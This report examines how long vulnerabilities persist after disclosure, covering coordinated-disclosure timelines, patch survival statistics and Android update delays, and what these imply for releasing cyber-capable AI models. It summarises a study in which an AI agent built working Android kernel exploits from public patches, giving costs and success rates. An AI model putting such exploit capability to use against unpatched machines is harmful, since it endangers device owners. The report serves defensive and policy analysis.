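# How long vulnerabilities persist after disclosure and what that implies for releasing cyber-capable AI models

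## From a reported flaw to a repaired machine

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the maker did not intend, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw. A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, but it protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it. Some machines get the patch after weeks, others after years, and a few never get it.

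AI has made that delay a more pressing problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, now finds several a week in targets where it once found a few a year, according to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). Developers of cyber-capable models, meaning AI models able to find or exploit serious vulnerabilities with little human help, have to decide who gets access and when. A common plan is to let defenders use a model before attackers have an equally capable one. How much this helps depends largely on how fast machines get repaired. Researchers have measured that speed many times, but their numbers are easy to misread for anyone who doesn't know the steps between discovery and repair.

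### One flaw, step by step

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, is a useful example because its dates are public. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on a large share of the world's servers. The flaw entered the code in 2017 and lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Nobody reported it until early 2026, when researchers found it in about an hour of AI-assisted scanning, according to press reports gathered in Tux Machines' *Lots of Coverage About 9 Year Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026).

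At that point, perhaps only the finders knew about the flaw. They reported it privately to the kernel's security team on 23 March, according to the timeline in UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. The team and the developers it called in had a patch in the main kernel code by 1 April, nine days later. The flaw was then "patched upstream", meaning fixed in the original project's code but not necessarily on the machines that run it.

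Almost everyone gets the kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat rather than straight from the project. The distribution packages the kernel with other software and adapts each fix to the older versions its customers run. On 29 April, four weeks after the upstream patch, the people who found the flaw published a description of it and a working exploit. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reported in *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026) that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel by then.

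The kernel developer Greg KH (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, explained that the security team's role ends once a fix lands in the main code. The team makes no announcements, however serious the flaw, and has worked this way for most of the time since 2005. Finders can warn distributions on a private mailing list, but the distributions receive that warning only if someone sends it. Records kept by Openwall, which hosts the list, show that a flaw can be kept secret there for at most 14 days. The fix had been public since 1 April, and the flaw received its CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, on 22 April, but fixed kernels were still not out before the exploit.

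Repairs then arrived at different times. Debian had a fixed kernel for its current version by 1 May. Ubuntu first sent out a stopgap that switched off the affected component, as described in Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). It later replaced the stopgap with fixed kernels, and one of the notices for them, Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026), is dated 19 May.

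A machine can stay vulnerable even after a patch is installed. Ubuntu's automatic updates install a new kernel within 24 hours of its release, but the old one keeps running until somebody restarts the machine, which may take a while on a busy server. In companies, updates usually go through an administrator. Li (2019), in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*, surveyed and interviewed more than 100 administrators and divided their work on an update into five stages, each of which can delay the repair: learning that the update exists, deciding whether to install it, preparing, deploying it, and dealing with whatever it breaks.

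The same chain exists outside Linux. A phone maker waits for patches from the maker of its chips. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the delay between suppliers the upstream patch gap, and points out that a flaw isn't fixed for users until the update is on their device.

### Why a patch also informs attackers

Comparing the code before and after a patch shows which lines changed, and attackers can often work out the flaw from that. Anyone can make this comparison with open-source software. In an older argument on the oss-security mailing list about whether to delay announcements, a developer who signs as Jason said that attackers who read the log of code changes already have the flaw, so a delay holds back only the official announcement. When a company publishes only the finished program, attackers have to reconstruct the change from it, which used to take skill and time. Silvanovich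 now considers zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", because language models do much of the reconstruction.

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can know of a flaw and a given machine is still unfixed. It therefore opens no later than the first public patch, which for Copy Fail came on 1 April. It can open earlier if an attacker finds the flaw independently.

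Some vulnerabilities are officially disclosed long after they first appear in a project's public records. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for 20,951 vulnerabilities and found that it was a year or more in 15.4% of cases. A manual review of 94 of these slow cases found a median of 9 days to a patch and 619 days to disclosure. Because these cases were chosen for being slow, the 619-day median does not describe the typical vulnerability. It does show that a flaw can be patched quickly but disclosed late, which leaves users who wait for disclosure before updating exposed to anyone who has read the code. Disclosure can also come before the patch. In an earlier study of 3,094 vulnerabilities, cited in the same paper, 26.4% had no patch 30 days after disclosure.

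Security professionals distinguish a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists, from an n-day, one that is public or patched but still present on many machines. Some headlines on 29 April called Copy Fail a zero-day. It was an n-day by this definition, because the upstream patch was four weeks old, but Ubuntu users that morning still had no fixed kernel to install.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps an official list of flaws under real attack, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* says that a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, which may be to unplug a product that its maker no longer supports. A failed attack counts as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing an exploit does not.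 CISA added Copy Fail on 1 May, two days after the exploit came out, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* alert.

### The terms of coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells the maker privately, then publishes the details after an agreed period, commonly 90 days. The private period gives the maker time to write a patch before attackers hear of the flaw. The deadline exists because a maker under no pressure may never write a patch. CERT/CC, a long-established US coordination centre, holds to its deadline whether or not a patch exists, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

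Many finders add a second period after the patch comes out to give users time to install it. Project Zero allowed 30 days from 2021. Anthropic, the AI developer, allows about 45 days under terms that run to the end of 2026. The public may learn a little earlier that a disclosure is coming. Since mid-2025, Project Zero has published the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but no details of the flaw. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* list includes a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

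These periods are shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old periods assumed that fixes take human time to write and that a second person is unlikely to find the same bug soon. Models can now help write the fix, and when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page goes furthest, telling reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, considered that rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, and settled on 30 days. CPANSec, the security group for the Perl language's code archive, halved its period, partly so that users can protect themselves even when no fix is ready (*Revised disclosure delay*, 2026).

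| Organisation | Earlier terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Silvanovich, for Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install the patch | 90 days from the report, with nothing added; 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days; full details 45 days after a patch | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others; full details 30 days after a patch; for reports from 1 January 2027 |
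| GNOME | 90 days | 30 days, for reports from 1 August 2026 |
| CPANSec | 28 days | 14 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | unchanged |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing a flaw's details after a patch is released. Silvanovich dropped the delay, arguing that it creates "a false sense of secrecy" once attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day delay so that users can install the fix before a detailed account is public. The delay protects some machines for a month if many less able attackers still rely on published accounts, but if nearly all attackers can do without them, it protects almost nobody and withholds useful information from defenders.

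Makers also warned Project Zero that under a very short deadline, they might fix the bugs it covered before worse ones, or stop trying if they could not meet it. Project Zero therefore chose a gradual schedule. In practice, deadlines are also flexible. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, cuts the period to 7 days for a flaw already under attack, and in November 2026 gave another 30 days to projects that had let serious reports run past the 90-day limit.

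None of these terms requires that anyone's machine be repaired by the end. They govern when information comes out.

### Reading a survival curve

Researchers track repairs with a survival curve, a tool borrowed from medical statistics. It plots the share of affected machines still unfixed against time. In an invented example, 100 machines have the same flaw, a patch is published on day 0, and the study lasts one year. For simplicity, every repair happens on one of five days.

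| Day | Repaired that day | Still unfixed | Average repair time of the machines repaired so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 7 | 30 | 70 | 7 days |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 16 days |
| 90 | 20 | 30 | 37 days |
| 180 | 10 | 20 | 55 days |
| 365 | 5 | 15 | 73 days |

The third column gives the curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. The half-life, the time until half of the machines are fixed, is 30 days. The flat part on the right is the long tail, here the 15 machines still unfixed after a year.

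For those 15, the study has no repair time, only a lower limit of 365 days. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out and averaging the rest gives 73 days, which understates the average. If all 15 had been repaired on day 366, the average over the whole group would be 117 days, and if they had taken three years, it would be 227. The half-life is 30 days in each of these calculations.

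Leaving out the open cases can also make a neglectful company look better than a diligent one. If a second company repairs its first 50 machines on the same days as the company in the table and then stops, its reported average repair time stays at 16 days. The company in the table, which kept repairing its old machines, reports 73 days. Both have a half-life of 30 days, so half-life alone does not show the difference. A useful report therefore gives both the half-life and the share of cases still open at some late date.

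Machines can also drop out of a study halfway. Suppose owners scrap 10 of the 50 machines still unfixed after day 30, and 20 of the remaining 40 are repaired on day 90. Counting the scrapped machines as repaired gives 20 unfixed out of 100, or 20%. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together the share that stays unfixed at each repair date, counting only machines still under observation:

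$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of machines repaired on date $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number unfixed and still under observation just before. The factors are 0.5 for day 30 and 20/40 for day 90, so the estimated share still unfixed is 25%. The method assumes that the machines lost from observation would have been repaired at the same pace as the others. Machines close to being scrapped would probably have been repaired more slowly, so 25% is likely still too low.

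The same problem appears in real figures. Empirical Security sells this kind of analysis, and its *Remediation Half‑Life* uses older data on more than 500 organisations and 3 billion findings, where a finding is one flaw on one machine. The half-life was about 159 days and the average repair time about 183. If organisations closed findings at a constant rate, a half-life of 159 days would imply an average of 229 (the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2), and a long tail of slow repairs would normally raise that average. The reported average of 183 is lower, which suggests it covers only closed findings.

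### What the measurements get wrong

Much of the public data comes from scanning the internet from outside. In *How quickly do we patch?*, a note for the SANS Internet Storm Center, Kopriva (2025) uses such data and is frank about its weaknesses. He took 30 months of daily counts from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for flaws in the KEV catalogue. For most of these flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell slowly, in a roughly straight line that levelled off towards the end.

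Shodan could recognise only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws then in the catalogue. It also works passively, inferring flaws from the information a system exposes without testing for them. This method gives wrong results when a supplier backports a fix, which means adding the repair to an old version and keeping the old version number. Ubuntu did this for Copy Fail, and the repaired kernel for its 2022 release is still version 5.15, with only the trailing digits changed. A scanner that checks only the main number will count a repaired machine as vulnerable. Tools inside a company can make the opposite error, for instance by counting a machine as repaired because the new kernel is on its disk, even though nobody has restarted it.

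Kopriva's curves also had a few sudden drops, which he attributes to old systems being retired. The number of vulnerable Exchange mail servers, for example, fell sharply in late April and early May 2023, just after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013 on 11 April. He infers the cause from the timing, but no better explanation is obvious. Retiring a vulnerable server leaves attackers with one fewer target, so these drops belong in a measure of exposure but not in a measure of how fast people install patches. Anyone who mistakes them for patching will overestimate how quickly people will install the next patch.

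Studies also measure repair time from different starting points. For example, an Ubuntu machine that installed the fixed kernel and restarted on 19 May was repaired 57 days after the private report, 48 days after the upstream patch, 20 days after the public announcement, and 18 days after the flaw entered the KEV catalogue. All four figures are correct, but 48 days is the best measure of the exposure window, because anyone could read the patch from 1 April. The KEV date is the most misleading starting point, because a flaw may enter the catalogue long after it became public. SecurityWeek noted that some entries concerned flaws discovered more than a decade earlier. By then, most of the machines that are easy to patch have been patched, so a study that starts from the KEV date mostly tracks the slower ones.

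Giving a cyber-capable model to selected defenders first creates a head start, the time defenders have a capability before attackers have an equal one. The head start helps only to the extent that machines are repaired during it. After defenders find and report a flaw, someone must still write a patch and owners must install it. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by 2 November 2026, and the glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines "patched" as patched upstream. Suppose defenders have a 90-day head start and find a flaw on the first day. At the pace of Copy Fail, the upstream patch would take 9 days and Ubuntu's fixed kernel another 48. Owners would then have 33 days to install it, and on the invented curve above, half of the machines would still be vulnerable when attackers got an equal model.

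## Company servers and computers

The largest current dataset on how fast companies fix security flaws in their machines comes from Qualys, a US firm whose software scans its customers' computers for them. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) uses 1.01 billion records from November 2021 to October 2025, drawn from a customer base of more than 10,000 organisations. Each record follows one flaw on one machine. All the flaws are in the KEV catalogue, so attackers had already used them somewhere and the owners had good reason to hurry. Verizon, a US telecoms company, includes a condensed version of the analysis in its annual study of break-ins, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

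Qualys also sells tools that repair flaws automatically, and it concludes that companies need such tools. Its measurements are more reliable than its explanations of them.

### Flaws known to be under attack

The table gives the share of cases still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw. CISA often lists flaws late, so the true exposure windows were longer.

| Year to 31 October | Cases recorded | Open at day 7 | Open at day 28 | Open at day 91 | Open at day 364 |
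|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

The catalogue was new in 2022, so that year is a poor basis for comparison. Repair improved up to 2024 but worsened in 2025, when 35% of cases were still open after four weeks, up from 27% a year earlier. Interpolating between the figures for day 7 and day 28 gives a half-life of about two and a half weeks in 2025.

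In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, blames a much larger workload. The median closed case took 9 days from detection to repair in both 2024 and 2025, which Abbasi takes as evidence that teams worked as fast as before.

The workload grew, but probably by less than the number of cases did. That number rises when more flaws come under attack, but also when Qualys gains customers or a customer scans more of its machines. Qualys says the number of organisations grew only modestly, which leaves more attacked flaws and wider scanning as the main causes. Verizon counted distinct flaws instead. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026), the median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. That is a rise of 45%, compared with 78% for Qualys' cases.

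Qualys' other measure, which starts when a scan first detects the flaw on a machine, also casts doubt on the volume explanation. On this measure, the share still open after a week rose only from 58.3% to 60.2% between 2024 and 2025, so most of the first-week increase arose before detection. Organisations may have taken longer to find their affected machines, or Qualys may have begun scanning machines that had been vulnerable all along. Neither would mean that repair teams were overloaded. Qualys gives only the day-7 figure for this measure, so later weeks may look different.

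The 9% tail, about 47 million cases that Qualys describes as "structurally stuck" after a year, needs even more caution. Qualys published this analysis in May 2026, so it could not have tracked a flaw listed in October 2025 for a full year. The short follow-up seems more likely to make the tail look worse than it is, although Qualys, which acknowledges the limitation, thinks it makes the tail look slightly better. The number of cases open at day 364 (47.3 million) is almost the same as the number open when observation ended (47.1 million), which suggests that Qualys counted younger open cases as if they had lasted the year. In the three earlier years, owners later closed between 29% and 44% of the cases that were open at day 364. The 5.1% for 2024 is a firmer estimate of how much stays open for a year.

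Short follow-up also lowers the average repair time, which fell from 32 to 24 days between 2024 and 2025. The average covers only closed cases, so it leaves out the slowest repairs of 2025, which were not yet finished.

### Why 9 days and 43 days can both be right

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations fully repaired only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. These figures look much worse than those from Qualys, which found that owners had closed 91% of cases, with a median of 9 days.

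Qualys counts machines, while Verizon appears to count a flaw as fully repaired only when an organisation has fixed it on every affected machine, so Verizon's repair time depends on the last machine to be fixed.

Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, shows how much the share of machines repaired can differ from the share of organisations that have finished repairs. In Qualys' data, the average organisation had about 400 affected machines. It had repaired more than half of them by day 23, but 65 were still vulnerable at day 91. After a year it had repaired 96% of them, but it would still count as unfinished because 15 were vulnerable.

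A rough calculation shows how 91% of machines can be repaired while 26% of organisations repair all of theirs. Suppose each machine has a 91.1% chance of repair, independently of the others. An organisation with 14 affected machines would then repair all of them with a probability of 0.911 to the power of 14, or about 27%. In practice, companies tend to patch their machines together, which raises the chance of repairing them all, but many have far more than 14 machines, which lowers it.

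Both medians also leave out unfinished repairs. If organisations finished repairing only 26% of flaws, most flaws have no completion time, so a median across all of them would not exist. The 43-day median almost certainly covers only completed repairs.

Whether never-closed cases are counted makes a large difference in Qualys' own report. For 2025, the main text gives the share still open 90 days after listing as 12%, while the appendix gives 21%. Qualys says the two parts use slightly different twelve-month periods. But removing the 47.1 million never-closed cases from the appendix's figures lowers its share to 13%, so the main text probably covers closed cases only.

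Verizon's reported slowdown from 32 to 43 days may not be a fair comparison either. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors attacks across the internet, summarised the previous year's report as giving 32 days for edge devices (equipment such as firewalls that connects a private network to the internet) and 38 days for all catalogued flaws. SecurityWeek also reported the 32 days as the figure for edge devices. If the 43 days covers all catalogued flaws, the median rose by 5 days rather than 11. The fall from 38% to 26% doesn't have this problem, because GreyNoise reports the 38% as a figure for all catalogued flaws.

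Tenable, a Qualys competitor that also supplied data to Verizon, found slow repair too. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that more than half of the affected machines were unrepaired in nearly every product category, and that software development tools were the worst. Qualys' total probably looks better because it includes huge numbers of ordinary Windows computers, which companies patch quickly.

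Slow repair matters because attackers exploit flaws before they are fixed. Exploiting a flaw was the first step in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied for 2025, up from 20%, and it overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of its report. The percentage covers breaches with a known point of entry and leaves out those caused by employees' errors or misuse. runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026) notes that the other 69% began in other ways, such as phishing. Perfect patching would not have stopped those breaches or any zero-day attacks.

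### Ordinary flaws and different kinds of machine

Most flaws never enter the KEV catalogue, and companies repair these uncatalogued flaws more slowly. Empirical Security reports a half-life of 159 days for flaws of all kinds, a figure from the second volume of *Prioritization to Prediction* (2019), a research series by the Cyentia Institute and the security company Kenna. The half-life for catalogued flaws is two and a half weeks. The gap is partly due to the figures covering different periods and samples, but companies also prioritize flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

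This difference matters for flaws found with AI models. When a defender uses a model to find a flaw and reports it privately, there are no known attacks, so many owners will treat the patch as routine. The catalogue figures are therefore too optimistic for these flaws until an attack comes to light.

Even for ordinary flaws, the half-life depends heavily on which machines a study includes. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, which summarises the same series, has a curve for "active assets" with a half-life of about a month and 16% of flaws still open after a year. Machines that have dropped out of use, which nobody is likely to patch, may account for part of the difference between one month and five.

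In Cyentia's charts, most of which date from 2020, the type of equipment makes a bigger difference to how long flaws stay open than almost anything else. Half of the flaws on Microsoft systems were fixed within 36 days, compared with 369 days for network equipment. About 15% of flaws on Microsoft and Apple computers were still open after a year. Flaws were fixed much more slowly on versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported than on current ones.

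Qualys found a similar divide in newer data on 52 prominent flaws, chosen because the dates of the first attacks were known. On desktops and laptops, the median repair time was consistently less than 14 days. The median was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, which runs business applications on servers, and 232 days for one in the software of Cisco network equipment. Repair times for Spring4Shell, a flaw in a toolkit for building business applications, had an especially long tail, with a median of 49 days and an average of 266.

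In Cyentia's data, small, medium and large organisations repaired flaws at similar speeds, since large ones have more staff but also more machines. Companies fixed the least severe flaws fastest, and flaws with the top severity score of 10 were among the slowest to be fixed. Repair time depends more on where a flaw sits and how easily the owner can update that machine than on how severe the flaw is.

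### Exchange servers that missed the first months

*Patch vs. Workaround*, by Ferreira, Salesky and Lopes of Bitsight, which scans the internet to rate companies' security, tracked a long-lasting flaw in Microsoft Exchange, the widely used mail server, from July 2023 to December 2024. The flaw formed half of an attack called ProxyNotShell, which lets somebody with an ordinary mail account take over the server.

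The scans found 44,180 vulnerable systems. Over the 18 months, owners fixed 11,141 of them, about a quarter. Roughly 7,500 of these ended up with the patch and 3,500 with a workaround, a settings change that blocks the attack without updating the software.

The researchers sent each server a harmless probe and used the reply to determine whether the server was vulnerable. A version check would have counted the 3,500 servers with workarounds as vulnerable.

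Microsoft had disclosed the flaw in September 2022 and patched it that November, so every server in the study had already gone at least eight months without the patch. The one-quarter repair rate therefore applies to servers that were late to be patched, not to Exchange servers in general. Repair of these servers also slowed with time. Owners fixed 4,254 systems within 90 days and 2,629 in the next 90, while 1,343 took more than a year. Some of the 33,039 with no observed repair may have gone offline.

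Cloud hosts and other service providers accounted for 14,669 of the vulnerable systems, and only 22% of those were fixed. Part of the reason seems to be that, as Ferreira and colleagues note, it is often unclear whether the provider or its customer should repair a hosted server. Healthcare had the highest rate of the 23 sectors, at 54%.

### Why repairs take so long

An organisation can't patch a machine it doesn't know about. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), a review of academic and industry research on why organisations leave flaws open, lists missing inventories among the main reasons. Large companies have thousands of devices, and remote work and separately run departments make them harder to track. The US credit agency Equifax had no full list of its systems when attackers stole data on 147 million people in 2017, and it relied on individual software developers to notice new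 patches. Its chief information officer later described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down".

Companies may delay patching even the machines they know about, because patches can break things. In 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and banks, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion in the US alone. In one survey that Nurse cites, more than half of the professionals thought a badly executed patch was more likely than a data breach to destabilise their systems. Administrators therefore test a patch on spare machines, then seek approval and wait until the business can tolerate a restart. For medical devices in Britain's health service, official guidance allows for about three months between a patch's release and its installation.

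All of this takes staff time, and new patches keep arriving. Small firms often have no security staff, while large firms must coordinate theirs across departments that depend on the same systems. In another survey, 72% of respondents had left patches uninstalled because they struggled to decide which to install first.

Some machines have no patch to install. The maker may have stopped issuing updates, or a contract may leave the work to a supplier. Installing protective software on such a machine can void its warranty.

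Delay can also be a reasonable choice. Of 48,172 flaws published in 2025, Qualys counted 357, or 0.74%, that were remotely exploitable, had working exploit code, and were already being exploited. An administrator who postpones a random patch to avoid an outage will usually suffer no attack as a result. But this depends on attackers ignoring most flaws because exploits take too much work to write, and cyber-capable models could reduce that work.

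An unpatched machine can still be hard to attack, because a company can isolate it or block the attack at the firewall while it tests the patch. Qualys recommends such measures for servers that take months to patch, but its survival curves can't show how many unpatched vulnerabilities are already protected this way.

### Is there a "speed of light" for repairs?

Verizon suggests that the Qualys data may be a first measurement of a theoretical limit on how fast organisations can fix vulnerabilities, which it calls a "speed of light". In the passage that runZero quotes, organisations "at their very best" fix 30–40% of catalogued cases in the first week after detection. The share has been steady, at between 36% and 42% in each of the four years. Tod Beardsley, who wrote the runZero article and used to head vulnerability response at CISA, takes this to mean that companies will always have to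 choose which flaws to fix first.

The 36–42% figure is weak evidence of a physical limit because it is an average over all the organisations in the data, including neglectful ones. A limit would show up among the fastest organisations, but Qualys does not publish separate curves for them. Empirical Security and Cyentia both found enormous variation between individual firms, which would be odd if a physical limit constrained them all.

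The average also combines laptops that update overnight with servers that need months of planning, so it will change if the mix of machines changes, even if nobody works faster. Only the first-week figure has held steady. The share of vulnerabilities still open at day 28 fell from 44.6% to 27.0% in two years, so organisations were able to speed up much of the patching process.

Patching schedules could explain part of the first-week pattern. If a company patches its servers once a month and flaws turn up on random days, only about a quarter of the repairs will fall within a week of detection. The company chooses the schedule, and could patch weekly if it were willing to risk more outages.

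Qualys offers some evidence that certain organisations do better. In 2025, owners repaired 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. Abbasi credits a minority of organisations that use threat intelligence to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. Some may do so, but a company that installs every monthly Windows update would also fix many flaws before CISA lists them. The count also depends on CISA's timing, because a later listing gives everyone longer to patch. Qualys does not say how many organisations are in this minority or how they compare with the rest on the same equipment.

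The case for automation is stronger for desktops and laptops than for servers. Desktops and laptops are patched fastest in Qualys' data, and automatic patching is already common on them. On servers, software can shorten the search for affected machines and the paperwork, but somebody still has to accept the risk that a patch will stop the business from running. Qualys has not published a comparison of similar servers with and without automatic repair, which is the evidence a buyer of its tools would most need.

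## Phones and software that updates itself

Unlike company administrators, few phone owners weigh a patch against the risk of an outage. The owner taps a button to install an update or lets it install overnight. On Android phones, much of the delay comes before the owner can install the update, while the fix passes from one team or company to the next.

### How a fix reaches an Android phone

Android, Google's operating system for phones, runs on the Linux kernel. A kernel fix reaches an owner in five steps:

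1. Linux developers add the fix to the main kernel code, where anyone can read it.
2. They copy it to older versions of the kernel that they still support.
3. Google merges it into its common kernel, which is Linux plus Android's own changes.
4. Google copies selected fixes from the common kernel into dated release branches, such as the one for April 2026.
5. The phone maker builds firmware from one of these branches, adds the drivers for its own hardware, and sends the result to owners.

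*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,464 kernel flaws and found that developers fix newer kernel versions sooner, while flaws remain unresolved in older ones. A flaw's severity score made almost no difference to how quickly developers fixed it. Phones tend to run older versions. In September 2026, Google's Pixel 10 was still on version 6.6, when Linux had reached at least 6.18.

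Google has shortened parts of the update chain. Its Treble project separated Android from the hardware makers' software, so a phone maker can update Android without waiting for new drivers. Its Mainline project delivers some core components directly through the Google Play store, as *Taming the Security-Energy Paradox* (2026) explains. Kernel fixes still depend on firmware updates from the phone maker.

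### Can a public AI model exploit the delay?

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether a publicly available AI model could turn public Linux patches into working attacks on Android phones. They started with every Linux kernel flaw that received a CVE number between January 2024 and September 2026 and narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel flaws with a CVE number | 10,301 |
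| In code that an ordinary Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Could corrupt or leak the kernel's memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a specific Android kernel | 152 |
| Reproduced from an ordinary app on a virtual phone | 38 |
| Turned into a working exploit | 17 |

For the last two stages, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received the public patch, the kernel's source code and a virtual phone. It had no web search or guidance, and each attempt could cost at most $1,250. The exploit had to be an ordinary app that took full control of the phone with its normal defences on. A separate program then ran the app on a fresh virtual phone that the agent couldn't access, and checked whether the app could read a protected file. Another model checked that the exploit used the intended flaw.

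The successful attempts took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees. Including the screening and all the failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per working exploit. That figure excludes the researchers' work in building the system.

Most of the exploits were reliable. Over ten runs each, the median exploit worked nine times, although one worked three times and another once. The researchers then loaded old, unpatched firmware onto real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. The agent adapted nine of the exploits to these phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

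Ten of the 38 reproduced flaws already had a published exploit, and the agent succeeded on seven of those. It could not look up the exploits, but it might have seen some in training. Memory is unlikely to explain the other ten successes, because the researchers knew of no published exploit for those flaws. The agent could probably have exploited more than 17 flaws with a larger budget, because 16 of its 21 failed attempts ended when the money ran out.

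An important limit of these results is that each exploit starts from an app already on the phone, so an attacker must first persuade the owner to install the app or use a second flaw to get in.

### Where the 181 days go

Shehada and Qian then traced when the fixes for the 17 flaws arrived. Where Google fixed an affected release branch, it did so a median of 21.5 days after the upstream patch. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones.

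The 181-day median comes from only eight flaw-device pairs, six on the Pixel 9 and two on the Pixel 10, so more data could easily change the exact figure. But none of the eight fixes arrived within 60 days, and seven took more than 90. The median excludes another nine pairs that were still unfixed in the last firmware the researchers examined, and including them would make it longer.

Shehada and Qian conclude that most of the delay occurs between Google's common kernel and the phone. But the 21.5-day median also leaves out cases still without a fix, so the two stages are harder to separate than the medians suggest. The researchers could measure 201 cases in which a vulnerable branch received the fix and 196 in which it did not. Across all these cases, the median was at least 71 days.

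Unfixed branches matter because a phone can stay on one for months. Google had fixed one of the flaws in a release branch by 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older, unfixed branch until at least 15 September. In those 76 days, Google issued three firmware releases and two kernel updates for the phone, and an owner who promptly installed all of them was still vulnerable to the flaw. Four of the eight completed fixes reached the phone only when Google moved it to a different branch.

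Phone makers may also not know which fixes are urgent. Google's monthly Android Security Bulletins list flaws that need fixing, and every Android phone displays a patch date that refers to one of these bulletins. Only 3 of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared in a bulletin, so a phone can show a current date and still contain the other 14. The Linux kernel's own records help little, because its developers assign CVE numbers very broadly (5,031 in the first nine months of 2026) and deliberately add no severity ratings.

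Public attention may speed up the delivery of fixes. Fixes for GhostLock and Dirty Frag, two flaws that had attracted publicity, took a median of 96 days to get from Google's common kernel to the phones, compared with 161 days for the rest. This is only a hint, because it compares three cases with five. Even with publicity, the repair was not fast. Google released fixed Pixel firmware 62 days after somebody published how to exploit GhostLock on Android.

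Phone makers could run the same kind of screening themselves. Reducing 10,301 flaws to the 38 that an ordinary app could trigger cost about $2,300 in model fees, which is very little for a phone maker. Engineers could use the results to decide which fixes to prioritize, though they would still have to build and test the firmware.

### Chips, and phones that no longer get updates

Phone makers also depend on chip makers for patches to the software that runs a phone's modem, graphics and wireless chips. In *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?*, Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy (2024) collected 3,676 flaws in chipsets from the four companies that supply 99% of the smartphone market.

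The wait has two parts. When outside researchers reported a flaw, Samsung had a patch within 90 days in 47% of cases and Qualcomm in 20%. After the chip maker published the flaw, a quarter of the affected phone models had an update within 44 days, half within 71 and 95% within 266. (A later passage of the same paper gives 52 days for half of the models, without explaining the difference.)

These figures count phone models rather than individual phones, and they run only until an update is released, so they leave out any delay before the owner installs it. They also cover only flaws that a phone maker listed as fixed. About 41% of the flaws in the comparison appeared in no changelog. Phone makers may have fixed some of these without announcing it, so the share left unpatched could be below 41%, but owners have no way to find out whether a given unlisted flaw was fixed.

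The median gap between the first and last phone models to get a fix for the same flaw was 182 days. During that time, attackers can learn about the flaw from the first update.

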